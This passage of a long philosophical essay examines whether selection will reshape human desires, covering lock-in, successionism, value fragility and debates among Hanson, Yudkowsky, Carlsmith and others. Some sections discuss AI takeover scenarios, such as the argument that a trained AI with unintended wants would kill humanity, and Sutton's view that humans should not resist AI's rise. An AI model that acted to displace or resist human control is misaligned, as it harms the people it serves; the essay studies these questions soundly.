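Assadi argues that one of three conditions would have to hold for humanity to avoid an evolutionary future. The most obvious is a world government, which could forbid practices that bring an advantage but lead to outcomes nobody wants. Political units have grown larger over history, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government would also have to last, and even a million years is only a tiny part of the time that the Earth can still support life.

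Strong coordination among many independent powers is another possibility. In the 1970s, fishers at Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing without any outside authority. They limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. Each licence holder drew a spot by lot and moved along by one every day, so everybody had a turn at the good ones. The fishers watched each other and enforced the rules themselves.

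Countries find this harder, partly because they hide their strengths from each other and can't easily bind themselves to a promise. Assadi suggests that future technology could help with both problems. Reliable lie detectors might show that a leader is sincere, and rivals might jointly build robots to enforce a treaty. But technology could also make cheating easier. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write inspection software that looked honest but wasn't, for an imaginary nuclear disarmament treaty. The winning program would accept an object with very little fissile material as a genuine warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

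The remaining condition is a strong defensive advantage. If a group can easily hold its territory, it can ignore its competitors and live as it likes. The people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept their foraging way of life partly because, for most of history, farmers couldn't reach them. Distances in outer space might one day protect people in a similar way.

Assadi turns this into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

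P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

The second probability assumes that there is no world government, and the third assumes that there is also no strong coordination. Someone who gives all three probabilities 50% should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more. To get this lower bound below 1% with three equal figures, a person would have to be at least 78% confident that each condition will hold if those before it fail. This is only a lower bound because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition.

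The formula shows how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility, but it assumes that competition will decide the future whenever all three conditions are missing. Modern life gives some reason to doubt this. Assadi mentions that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and these countries haven't disappeared. He answers that wealth and rapid technological change have weakened competition for now. If technology eventually stops changing, selection will have time to act on whatever practices remain.

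He is also cautious about trying to prevent such a future. If people's decisions have mostly failed against competition in the past, a decision to stop it may fail too. And a world government could become a global tyranny, so he suggests that encouraging coordination among many powers may be more promising.

### Competing first and enjoying life later

Bostrom's argument assumes that living well slows a group down while it is competing. Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run future, pointed out in 2012 that a group could put off living well until the competition was over. According to Assadi, this was the first argument of its kind, and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, expanded on it the following year.

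The arithmetic depends on when a group pays for its pleasures. Take two groups of equal size, one that reinvests everything and grows by 2% a year, and one that spends a little on music and grows by 1.9%. After t years, the musical group's size as a fraction of its rival's is:

(1.019/1.02)^t

After 1,000 years the musical group is about 37% as large as its rival. After 10,000 years it is only about 1/18,000 as large, even though nobody would notice the difference between the groups in a lifetime.

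Now suppose the musical group postpones its music. Both groups grow by 2% a year until there is nothing left to claim, and they stay equal in size however long that takes. The musical group can then devote all its resources to music and still own half of the total, as long as nobody can take them. A one-time loss at the start would do little harm. If preparing for the later life of music used up 1% of the group's initial resources, the group would stay at 99% of its rival's size throughout the expansion.

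Shulman imagines two civilisations sending out self-copying probes to settle the galaxies, one that wants only to spread and one that wants to fill the universe with happy lives. The second civilisation's probes need some extra instructions about what to do at the end, but these would add very little to the information any probe must carry. Shulman suggests that they might slow the probes by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light years, the probes would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, or less than four days' travel at close to the speed of light. Because the universe is expanding, probes can only ever reach a limited number of galaxies, so this handicap has a limited time to matter.

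Christiano argued more generally that people who care about the distant future have reason to survive and gather resources, whatever they want the resources for. If everyone who cares does this equally well, selection will favour patience and have little effect on what patient people ultimately value. He thinks this hasn't happened so far because animals don't plan backwards from remote goals and parents can't pass their values on accurately. Both limits might disappear if people could design their successors. The economic models in which patient investors end up with the wealth give his argument some support.

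The reply seems right about costs, but it applies to fewer evolved desires than one might hope. Most desires are about the near future. Someone who wants dinner and company tonight will not wait ten thousand years for them, and so will lose influence to those who can wait. Christiano accepts that preferences of this kind will eventually have little influence. The desires for dinner and company would last only if patient people also wanted there to be people in the distant future who enjoyed them. They might well want that, but then these desires would have survived because somebody chose to preserve them.

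Waiting is also a problem. While the expansion lasts, the patient music lovers behave just like their rivals, and nobody plays any music. Their successors might forget why they were waiting or stop caring, although digital copying could make accidental changes very rare. They also need some assurance that the competition will end, which is why Assadi discusses the strategy for the case where defenders have the advantage. If attackers always had the upper hand, every group would have to keep arming itself, and the music lovers would never get to play music.

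*Should We Expect the Future to Be Good*, a premise-by-premise critique of Christiano's argument, doubts that anyone can assign a precise probability to a good future, because too many unknown factors will interact. That doubt about his optimism is reasonable, but it doesn't affect the narrower point that a one-time loss doesn't compound.

The deep uncertainty that *Should we expect the future to be good* describes is as much a problem for confident pessimists as for Christiano.

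### Who the breeder would be

Selection can produce gentle creatures if somebody chooses which ones reproduce. Boudry and Friederich make this point in *The Selfish Machine?*, as part of a debate about AI. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition could give the most influential AI systems selfish tendencies, though he acknowledged that unprecedented global coordination might prevent this.

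Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs also meet the usual conditions for natural selection. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. How domesticated an animal is depends on who controls its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since the great majority choose their own mates.

A domesticated animal has the traits its breeder wanted, and these need not be pleasant. People have bred dogs to fight, for example. Boudry and Friederich warn that an AI system built to kill enemy soldiers could be fully domesticated in their sense and still be very dangerous.

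Breeders shaped the desires of dogs, but it is harder to say who could do the same for humans. Parents who choose their children's genes are the obvious candidates, but millions of parents would make different choices, and selection would continue among them. A government could impose one standard on everybody, but it would face Bostrom's problem of competing with other governments. Humans have no counterpart to the far more powerful species that bred dogs, and most people would not want one.

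Culture may be easier to steer than genes. Boudry and Friederich observe that people used to copy many traditions without much thought but increasingly direct them on purpose. The laws that ended factory work for children are an example.

A breeder can also lose control of selection. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry separate "breeder" scenarios, where people decide which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments without human control. In Quillette, Boudry accepts the distinction but thinks the ecosystem scenario is further away than they suggest. The three reply in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) with the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay affordable measures against serious harm. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators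 need measurable thresholds to tell when a system has become able to evolve. Anyone who hoped to steer human desires would need similar thresholds, which don't yet exist.

### Whether our wishes will count for more than our ancestors' did

Hanson doubts that today's preferences will have much influence. In *Do We Rule Our Fate?*, he responds to the economist Tyler Cowen's forecast that people will still be recognisably human in 500 years. Cowen expected parents to choose children who were taller, cleverer and better-looking, but not very different from themselves. Cowen wrote that dogs have changed so much because humans controlled their breeding, and asked how dogs would look if they had controlled it themselves.

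Hanson answers that primates and human organisations have long had preferences, and that the wishes of the early ones had little influence on what their successors became. He asks why our wishes should have so much more influence. Five hundred years is also a long time at modern rates of change, since an economy growing by 4% a year would become about 300 million times larger. New technology would let people change designs without waiting for mutations, but he expects variation and selection to continue wherever the designs are stored.

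The historical record is a good reason not to assume that we are in control, but it is weaker evidence that control is impossible, because no earlier primate knew that it was evolving or could edit a gene. Assadi makes a similar point about world government, which was technically impossible for most of history. Even Hanson accepts that enough coordination and foresight might eventually make control possible.

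### Whether a halted civilisation would rot

Hanson thinks people would regret stopping selection, even if they could do it. In *On Evolved Values*, he says that halting evolution would take a strong government over the whole civilisation, and would work only until that civilisation met expanding aliens. Until then, the civilisation might slowly decay while holding on to its old values.

He develops the worry in *Will World Government Rot?*, which observes that some kinds of systems innovate and grow over time while others decay and die. Old software becomes hard to change, and old firms lose out to new ones. A decaying firm or country now does limited damage because others can replace it, but nothing could replace a single government that ran everything.

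Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the lack of rivals. He argues that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anybody, and that stagnation might make it more stable. Its rulers could avoid all change, which is easier than working out which changes are dangerous. Both may be right, since a civilisation could get steadily worse at everything and still last a very long time if there were no outsiders to take advantage.

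It is unclear how far the analogy with software and firms extends. A program often stops working because the programs around it have changed, and an old firm often fails because customers want something new. A world that had stopped changing would have fewer such problems, so Hanson's argument is stronger for a civilisation that froze its values while its surroundings kept changing.

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he also warns of a competent world government with bad values. He calls this the most worrying case and says he had missed it, having worried instead that a world government might decay, destroy civilisation or forbid people to settle space.

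### How values could become fixed

Lock-in is a state in which some values or institutions are fixed for a very long time. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill examines how this could happen. Values have kept changing partly because people die, can't choose what their children will value, and can't make institutions follow their wishes after they are gone. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove all three obstacles to lock-in.

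MacAskill's clearest example is a constitution that an AI system enforces. A dominant power would train a system to understand the constitution and aim to uphold it, then give it control over the police and the army. The power would store copies of the original system in many places in case some were destroyed. As the working systems learned and changed, the original could check whether they still had the same goals. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution meant.

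People might also live indefinitely and stay in power, or alter their own minds so that they could never give up a belief. Rulers who could design the next generation might not need to suppress dissent, because they could create citizens who were glad to obey. Designing people matters most for evolved desires, because it could preserve love and play for as long as civilisation lasts, or remove them within a generation if somebody powerful found them inconvenient.

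Technology and politics could also remove the usual causes of upheaval. A society that had already invented nearly everything would face few surprises from new inventions, and a single dominant power would have no rivals. Lock-in could happen even without a dominant power if star systems were very easy to defend. Whoever settled them first could then keep them, and the original division of space might last indefinitely.

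A regime wouldn't need all these tools at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can make itself secure for 10 years, uses that time to become secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". If such a government had a 95% chance of surviving each period, it would have about a 25% chance of surviving 27 of them, which would take more than a billion years. But the calculation assumes that the government can keep doubling its period of security, which is the hard part. Many past rulers have tried to secure their power for good, and none could keep the doubling going.

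Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to an earlier book by MacAskill, denies that immortality would make values stable. Cities, clubs and nations can last for centuries, yet their values change greatly, and individual people change their minds as they age. This is a fair objection to relying on long life alone. It is weaker against a system that regularly compares itself with a stored original, which no city or nation has been able to do. However, nobody has shown that such a check would work for centuries.

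MacAskill wants institutions that limit competition between values long enough for people to think carefully about which are best, and he admits that this means locking in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson replies that any power strong enough to hold back competition could also fix values permanently. He thinks competition might eventually make values converge, but he expects this to happen much faster if people set up a central authority to regulate competition.

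## Whether humanity is a passing phase, and whether that would matter

If nobody can reliably stop selection on human desires, one response is to accept it and regard humanity as a passing phase in the history of life. On this view, humans will change greatly or give way to other beings, those beings will be better than we are, and we should therefore accept or welcome them. A person can hold one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a pessimist may be sure that humanity will end and that nothing good will follow.

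### How long the human condition could last

Bostrom (2009) points out in *The Future of Humanity* that an estimated 99.9% of all species that ever lived on Earth are extinct. It would be surprising if ours lasted forever. But the figure covers about 3.5 billion years of life, so it is a poor guide to how soon ours will disappear. It also combines two kinds of extinction. A species can die out and leave no descendants, as the trilobites did, or it can evolve into something else, as some dinosaurs evolved into birds.

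Bostrom's better argument is about the human condition, the fairly narrow range of technology and circumstances in which people have lived so far. He considers four kinds of future: extinction, an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, a permanent plateau not far above the present level, and a "posthuman" condition in which life is radically different. He thinks the cycle and the plateau become less plausible the further ahead we look. For the cycle to continue, every collapse would have to be bad enough to destroy civilisation but not to kill everyone, and no recovery could go far enough to end the cycle.

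A plateau would require a reason for development to stop. A posthuman condition doesn't seem to violate the laws of physics. Technical difficulty would delay it but not prevent it if people could solve the problem in manageable steps. People might decide to stop, but every country would have to agree and then keep to the decision for tens of thousands of years. Bostrom adds that the surveillance or mind control needed to enforce this might itself transform the human condition.

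Small risks add up over such periods. Suppose that each century brings a 1% chance that the human condition ends, through either extinction or transformation. The chance that it lasts 10,000 years is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the chance that it lasts 100,000 years is less than one in 20,000. These results depend on the risk staying roughly constant. If it started at 1% and halved every century, there would be about a 98% chance that the human condition never ended. Bostrom allows for a similar possibility, that a very stable political system might preserve a plateau. Lock-in is one way this could happen.

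His argument shows much more about people's circumstances than about their desires. A posthuman condition, as he defines it, doesn't require any change in human nature. If everyone kept the yearly risk of death of a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about a thousand years, but people might still want friends and admiration. We also have very little experience of modern conditions to extrapolate from. Bostrom compresses the Earth's history into one year, and on that scale our species is less than 12 minutes old and the Industrial Revolution took place less than two seconds ago.

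### What would make later beings our descendants

Whether humanity would have changed or died out depends partly on who counts as a descendant. The obvious test, shared genes, works poorly if we care about whether human desires last. A biological descendant could share nearly all our genes and have no wish for company, and an emulation of a person would want whatever that person wanted despite having no genes.

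*Why I am not a successionist* defends a preference for one's own kind, which it treats as part of human biology and compares to preferring family members to randomly chosen people with similar traits. The preference is coherent, and few parents would swap their child for a more talented one. But parents love a particular child whom they know, so the comparison with family is weaker support for caring about the species in a hundred thousand years.

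Gradual change may not be enough to make later beings count as ours, because small steps can add up to a change of any size. Our own ancestors include fish, though at no point did a parent have offspring of an obviously different kind. Bostrom mentions the writer Jared Diamond's term "creeping normalcy" for a harmful change that people accept because it comes in steps too small to notice. The main advantage of gradual change is that it gives people who dislike where it is heading time to object.

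Culture is another candidate. Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson told the AI researcher Katja Grace that people are making AI systems in their own image. Hanson expected these systems' descendants to care about our old disputes, such as Plato versus Aristotle and Star Trek versus Star Wars. Grace replied that a chatbot can briefly pretend to care. They disagreed about whether a being that learns our culture also acquires the desires that produced it. It might not, because a machine could know every love poem without desiring anyone.

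Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that being "ours" is a matter of degree. He suggests that an agent should judge an outcome by adding up everyone's wellbeing, weighted by how closely connected each of them is to the agent:

S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

Here w(i) is the wellbeing of being i, and c(i) is the share of the agent's identity (memories, relationships, values and so on) that i carries. An egoist sets c at 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets it at 1 for every being that can fare well or badly. Hendrycks wants something in between, and he divides the credit for each piece of information among all who carry it.

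Suppose that a community's identity amounts to 100 units of information, and that a successor carries 30 units that no one else has. The successor's connectedness to the community is then 0.3. If a thousand identical successors carried those 30 units instead, each would have a connectedness of 0.0003, and the total would still be 0.3. Because identical copies don't raise the total, Hendrycks argues against replacing humanity with trillions of barely contented AIs. They would share little of our history, and making more of them wouldn't compensate for that.

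The same feature has the awkward consequence that, as far as a shared love of music is concerned, eight people who have it would count for as much as eight billion equally happy people who do. Bostrom could hardly accept that, since he thinks that missing out on a great many worthwhile lives would be a disaster. The idea that kinship comes in degrees is more convincing than this way of measuring it.

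### Whether evolution tends to improve things

The case for evolutionary progress starts from the history of life on Earth, which began with unconscious single cells and has produced animals with minds, language and reason. In the last few centuries, people have also become much healthier, richer and better informed. If the trend continues, whatever follows us should be better still.

Biologists and historians disagree about whether natural and human history tend towards greater complexity. Bostrom cites the writer Robert Wright, who argues that both do, and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who denied it. Gould's best-known explanation was that life began about as simple as it could be, so even undirected change would occasionally produce something more complex, while most living things remained bacteria. Greater complexity also doesn't necessarily mean greater value, since Bostrom's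 economy of unconscious modules would be far more complex than a village but would contain no conscious experience.

Bostrom replies that only planets where evolution went well have anyone to look back on it. Suppose an optimist thinks that life leads to intelligence on 90% of the planets where it starts, and a pessimist thinks the figure is 0.1%. An outsider who picked one of these planets at random and found intelligent beings there would have evidence favouring the optimist by 900 to 1. The beings themselves would find intelligence on their planet whichever theory was true, so on Bostrom's reasoning they learn nothing from it. Some philosophers disagree and hold that our existence is itself evidence for theories on which more observers exist, which would restore the 900 to 1 ratio.

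This reply also doesn't cover recent history. Even if the last three centuries had gone badly, people would still have been around to write about them, so the gains in health and wealth are evidence that modern conditions have been good for people. Bostrom's other reply, that the causes of past progress may not last even if that progress was nearly inevitable, does apply to these gains. For example, incomes rose because economies outgrew populations, and populations could outgrow economies if minds could be copied cheaply.

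Using history to judge our successors is also difficult because evolution gave us many of the standards by which we call its results good. Workers who had evolved to enjoy constant drudgery might see holidays as a defect in their ancestors' lives. Their satisfaction with how things had turned out would be no better evidence than ours that the outcome was good.

A better reason to expect improvement is that people might design their successors to think more carefully than people do. An article from Forethought argues that we should expect AI systems to make much better decisions than we do on a range of important subjects. It recommends giving decisions to systems willing to revise their values through careful philosophy, because locking in values close to today's would probably lose nearly all the value the future could have. This argument depends on how people design the systems, so it gives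 no reason to trust evolution. It also concerns who makes decisions, and humans could hand those over without disappearing.

### The case for welcoming successors

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. He expected them to outgrow us while we faded away like elderly parents. The comparison makes succession sound natural, even kind, but parents who are content to be outlived usually expect something they care about to continue in their children. People disagree about whether machines would continue anything we care about.

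The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn from trial and error, argues that AI or technologically augmented humans will inevitably take over from people as they are now. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that no organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, and that they won't stop at the human level. He added that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

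Patel accepted all of this, and much of it is plausible. The premise about disunity is most open to doubt, because it describes the present and the conclusion needs it to remain true. A world government or strong coordination could make it false, although there is no sign of either. Sutton's conclusion would also hold if augmented humans took over, and those successors might be people's own grandchildren, with most of their grandparents' desires.

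His reasons for welcoming this are separate from his reasons for expecting it. He describes four stages of the universe: dust, stars, planets that give rise to life, and now beings that other beings design. Until now, people could make new minds only by having children, without understanding how those minds worked. He thinks we should be proud of starting a stage in which minds understand and redesign one another. He says it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as strangers. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, Sutton recommends embracing the change "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

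But a transition can be enormously important without being good. Patel gave the political example of a Russian in 1900 who was unhappy with the tsar but would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer before supporting it. Counting the successors as part of the human family wouldn't make the transition good either. Nazis were human, and nobody would be reassured to hear that the next generation would be human Nazis.

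Sutton answered that most people have never had much control over the world, and that humanity's record is poor. He finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, since people want different futures and would fight over them. He prefers that people work towards their own local goals and that any change be voluntary. The voluntary condition is a good one, but it means people must be able to refuse a change, which is hard to reconcile with his advice, reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, that humans should not resist the rise of AI.

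Other advocates would welcome only some successors. Daniel Faggella hosts a podcast series, Worthy Successor, about which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future. The cosmologist Martin Rees appears in an episode that Faggella titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. On this view, we would have no obligation to step aside for a brilliant civilisation that had no conscious experience. The blog post *Should The Future Be Human?* adds other conditions, including individuality, art and curiosity. It notes that a machine with almost any goal would study physics, because physics is useful, but that the same may not be true of music.

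Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) are more cautious in *Human Extinction and AI*. They argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should prevent their extinction. They suggest thinking about a successor that could preserve and hand down this value in case extinction becomes unavoidable. Someone could support building such a successor as a precaution, without wanting it to replace humanity any sooner.

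Hanson compares two futures. In one, as Lantz paraphrases him, humanity coordinates to stop its descendants from changing much, stays in the solar system and slowly decays. In the other, it spreads across a million galaxies and its descendants become very weird by our standards. Hanson would choose the second, which is why he accepts strange descendants. He also thinks it would be unfair to control our descendants too tightly, since we wanted to choose what to become. He asks what would have happened if people in 1960 had decided what all future computers could be like.

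Computers are a poor analogy for humanity's replacement, because people kept improving them to suit their own wants, while replacing humanity would change whose wants count. The argument from fairness is stronger once our descendants exist and can object to their treatment. Until then, any choice we make, including letting things drift, helps determine which beings will exist and what they will want.

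In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, an episode of Faggella's podcast, Hanson warns that humanity is losing the capacities that made past civilisations robust. He is right that a successor that couldn't survive would do nobody any good for long. But Bostrom's imagined plague that kills every mammal would also be adaptive, so being adaptive is no evidence that a future is good. Bostrom suspects that few people would openly say that fitter beings deserve the world, but that deference to the "natural order" may still influence them.

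### Why value might be fragile

Most people who would welcome strange successors assume that they would find something worthwhile to do, even if we couldn't understand it. But in *Value is Fragile*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a future that didn't inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. Human value has many components, and he thinks losing just one can sometimes ruin everything.

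One of his examples is boredom. A mind that had nearly all our values but didn't mind repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feelings that people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything real, so it might feel that it had helped a friend when there was no friend. A third might make real discoveries but have no conscious experience, so nobody would enjoy them.

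Yudkowsky says he would be happy with a galaxy of beings whose pleasures he couldn't share and whose lives he couldn't understand. He argues that a taste for variety and strangeness is itself a human value, and that a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips wouldn't have it.

Yudkowsky argues that most possible minds would explore just as much as was efficient and then stop, rather than get bored as people do. A mind that never tried anything new would miss opportunities, but exploring is useful only up to a point. A diner who cared only about the quality of her meals might try every restaurant in town and then eat the same dish at the best one for the rest of her life. People, by contrast, want novelty even when they have good reason to think the next meal will be worse.

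Whether losing one component of value would ruin the future depends on how the components combine. Suppose that a future's value depends on novelty, consciousness and contact with reality, and that each scores 1 today. Removing novelty reduces the value from 3 to 2 if we add the scores, but from 1 to 0 if we multiply them. Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive to the extent that the components seem to multiply. This is easiest to believe about consciousness, because discovery and friendship seem to lose most of their point if nobody experiences them. It is harder to believe about novelty. Replaying one blissful moment forever would be a terrible waste, but many people would still prefer it to an empty universe.

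Even if the components multiply, weakening one is much less serious than removing it. Reducing novelty from 1 to 0.9 would lower the total by only a tenth. Selection on humans mostly changes the strength of a desire and rarely removes its machinery quickly, so fragility is a more immediate worry for minds that engineers build from scratch, which could lack a component from the beginning.

### Whether the argument condemns all changed descendants

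In September 2025, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published a book on AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue partly by analogy with evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans to reproduce, but they ended up wanting ice cream, sucralose (a sweetener with no calories) and sex with contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training an AI will likewise leave it with wants that its makers neither intended nor could have predicted, and that if it became powerful enough, it would kill us in the course of satisfying them. They also doubt that it would enjoy its victory, because they think a machine could feel joy, but only if its makers carefully designed it to.

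Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replies that the book's argument proves too much, because it also applies to any descendants who change through selection or training. If we divide future beings into a small "us" and a much larger "them", the same reasoning implies that they will kill us, because we can't predict what they will want and they will be far more powerful than we are. It would follow that we should prevent any large group of changed descendants from ever existing. Hanson finds this conclusion absurd, so he thinks something in the reasoning must be wrong.

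He suggests three possible mistakes. Joy may be common among minds rather than rare. Past selection or training may help predict what a mind will want later. And people may have a long time to respond to how new minds behave and reward good behavior, instead of losing all influence early.

Responding to a repost of Hanson's essay, Falk Lieder argued that the taste for sucralose was predictable, because a new substance can set off a mechanism that evolved to detect sugar. Erich Grunewald replied that this explains simple cases but not peacocks' tails, poetry, chess or monasticism. Both seem to be right. Someone who knew our ancestors' environment could have predicted that humans would like sweet things and company, but not that some would become monks and live in silence.

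Hanson had made a similar objection to an earlier paper on AI by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. In the text reposted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, he describes their fears as a new version of an old conflict between generations. Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success, but he argues that change has sped up, so people now live to see more powerful successors whose values they dislike. He uses the term "value totalitarians" for those who would slow all progress until they had complete control over their successors' values, though he concedes that their approach deserves consideration.

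The replies to that repost mostly discuss whether AIs are like children. One points out that people could also call a computer virus their "child", which would be no reason to treat it as one. Another argues that human generations have disagreed about things like which god to worship, and that converting the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware would be a far more serious disagreement. Humans have also rarely had both the power and the desire to exterminate the previous generation.

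Most people eventually become much weaker than their adult children, who often have values their parents dislike, yet the children hardly ever kill them. The children have inherited a capacity for affection, and they live under laws that they expect to need themselves one day. Unpredictable wants and superior power therefore don't lead to disaster unless the powerful also lack any attachment to the weak and any reason to keep to rules that protect them.

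Hanson anticipates the reply that human desires are harder to change than an AI's, but he sees little difference because culture makes people very pliable. The evidence on human desires counts against him, at least for the next few thousand years. People in every known society still want company and respect, whatever their culture has taught them to admire. Human descendants start with our whole set of motives, while an AI has to acquire its motives in some other way, and we can't assume they will be similar to ours.

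This answer is much weaker over a million years, or once engineers learn to redesign minds, because by then our biological descendants might differ from us as much as any machine does. Hanson also asks why a change should matter more because it happens quickly in calendar time, when fast minds may live through as many events in a year as humans do in centuries. One reason is that people alive today can react only at their own speed. But that is a reason for them to worry about fast changes first, not to be calm about slow ones.

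Hanson shows that people who fear AI because of its alien values should also have some fear of distant human descendants, but he doesn't show that both fears are mistaken. A comment on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* accepts the wider worry and compares a mind to a car engine. Most ways of putting iron together don't make a good engine, but that doesn't mean every change to an engine will break it. A knowledgeable engineer might improve it, while random changes to the blueprint would eventually wreck it. On this view, the danger is change that nobody guides, whether in machines or in people.

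The comparison slightly overstates the danger, because selection doesn't change things at random. It keeps whatever works, and some of what works, such as friendship between colleagues, is also valuable. But selection could stop favoring the things we value, and the comment is right that nothing in the process would correct this.

### Turning the argument on other people

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether an argument this general applies only to machines. He starts with a more precise version, which AI researchers call extremal Goodhart. Two measures that agree in ordinary cases can diverge when someone searches very hard for the highest score on one of them. In a forest, the sweetest fruit is usually nutritious, but a chemist who searches all possible molecules for the sweetest will find things like sucralose, which provide no nourishment. Similarly, if an AI's values differ only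 slightly from ours and it can rearrange the whole universe, the arrangement it ranks highest may be worth nothing to us.

But humans also differ slightly from one another. Carlsmith has friends who think it would be fine to repeat the best experience forever, or to live in a machine that simulates a wonderful life, two outcomes that Yudkowsky thinks would ruin the future. If they would still think so after careful reflection, Carlsmith notes, they are in effect paperclip makers from Yudkowsky's point of view. People with much more in common can diverge too. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, agree that hospitals are good. But classical utilitarians' ideal universe is full of bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer an empty one.

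Selfish people have different goals even if their minds work identically. For example, Bob may mainly want good things for Bob, while Sally mainly wants them for Sally. A shared human nature therefore doesn't guarantee that two people would approve of each other's plans for the universe.

Carlsmith argues that the obvious defence, that people would agree if they thought for long enough, is a convenient empirical claim that nobody has established. Yudkowsky himself says that the world corrects false beliefs but doesn't correct values in the same way, so a reflective mind could settle on any of many consistent sets of values. If that is why an AI's reflection might lead it to terrible values, it is hard to see why human reflection would be safe. People's values start much closer to each other's than to an AI's, but the argument includes no measure of how close they would need to be.

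The same reasoning applies to a person's own future self. Reading a book or falling in love may change someone's values slightly, and not always for good reasons. If every small difference in values were disastrous, she could trust only her present self, and would have to seize control of the universe before her values changed. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and he says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks a great many humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. But he argues that some of the assumptions behind the fear of AI lead toward this conclusion unless something else limits them.

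The assumption that one agent will pursue a single goal with almost unlimited power is the one that most needs qualifying. Few people could be trusted with that much power, even if their values were very like our own. When no one has it, differences in values matter less. A classical utilitarian and a negative utilitarian can be neighbours and support the same hospital, and a woman of 60 can disagree with much of what she believed at 20 without having destroyed anything she cared about then. So people who want later generations to have good lives don't need them to share exactly the same values. They have more reason to worry about the complete loss of something like consciousness or affection, and about anyone, human or not, who could impose one idea of the good on everybody else.

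## Wanting growth and novelty while keeping what we value

Most parents expect their children to disagree with them about something important, and many would be disappointed if they never did. People often hope, in the same way, that their distant descendants will discover things worth wanting that nobody has thought of yet. But someone who values friendship will also think a future without it would be worse, and the same goes for each of her other values. It is hard to see how she can welcome change in general while objecting to nearly every particular change.

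### Value deathism

In the blog post *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubted that human value is fragile. He wrote that it has always evolved, already takes many forms and will go on evolving along with technology. He hoped to become a "transhuman superbeing" himself, but he didn't want to force anyone to follow, and he wanted humanity in its old form to continue for those who preferred it. In the online exchange that followed, Hanson agreed that it would be "ok (if not ideal)" for our descendants' values to deviate from ours, as ours have from our ancestors'. He thought trying to set up a world government soon to prevent this would be riskier than letting it happen.

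Vladimir Nesov's *Value Deathism* (2010) compares this attitude to a common one about death. People hate the thought of death but believe it is almost impossible to avoid, so they persuade themselves that it is an illusion or even a good thing, and Nesov calls the view that it is good deathism. He argues that whether we can prevent a loss is a separate question from whether it is bad. If later beings have different values from ours, the future they make will be much worse by our values than it could have been, and a gradual change can end in the same place as a sudden one. We may be unable to stop this, but he thinks we should admit that it would be a loss.

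Nesov is right that the questions are separate, but Hanson had not confused them. Hanson conceded with "not ideal" that something would be lost, but he claimed that preventing the loss would be worse. Goertzel came closer to denying the loss, because he expected human value to survive as it evolved.

One reader replied to Nesov that what is possible should affect what we want. The reader argued that someone whose ultimate aim was to square the circle with a compass and straightedge should give it up on learning that it can't be done. Impossibility is a good reason to stop working toward something, but people who can't save a dying friend don't decide that the death is fine. Another reader asked who would accept $1,000 now if it meant that someone would torture their family a minute after their own death. Almost nobody would, so it is normal to care about a future one won't see.

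Puberty changes everyone's values without their consent, and the most awkward reply for Nesov came from a reader who asked whether adults are worse off for valuing sex. Few adults think so, though they are judging by the values that puberty gave them. Puberty also mostly adds a desire, and adults might be less comfortable with a second puberty that took one away, such as their interest in friends.

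### Extending a value and replacing it

Another commenter thought the word "change" caused much of the confusion. When people face a situation that is new to everyone, they have to decide what to value in it, and they can do this by applying more general values they already hold. That is quite different from replacing one value with another. One of Nesov's readers gave the example of lending money at interest. Our ancestors disapproved of it, but the reader believed they would change their minds if they could see how well loans work in a modern economy. If they objected because lenders ruined the poor, they could care just as much about the poor and still approve of a loan that helps a poor family buy a house. A descendant who enjoyed ruining the poor, by contrast, would have replaced that concern with a different value.

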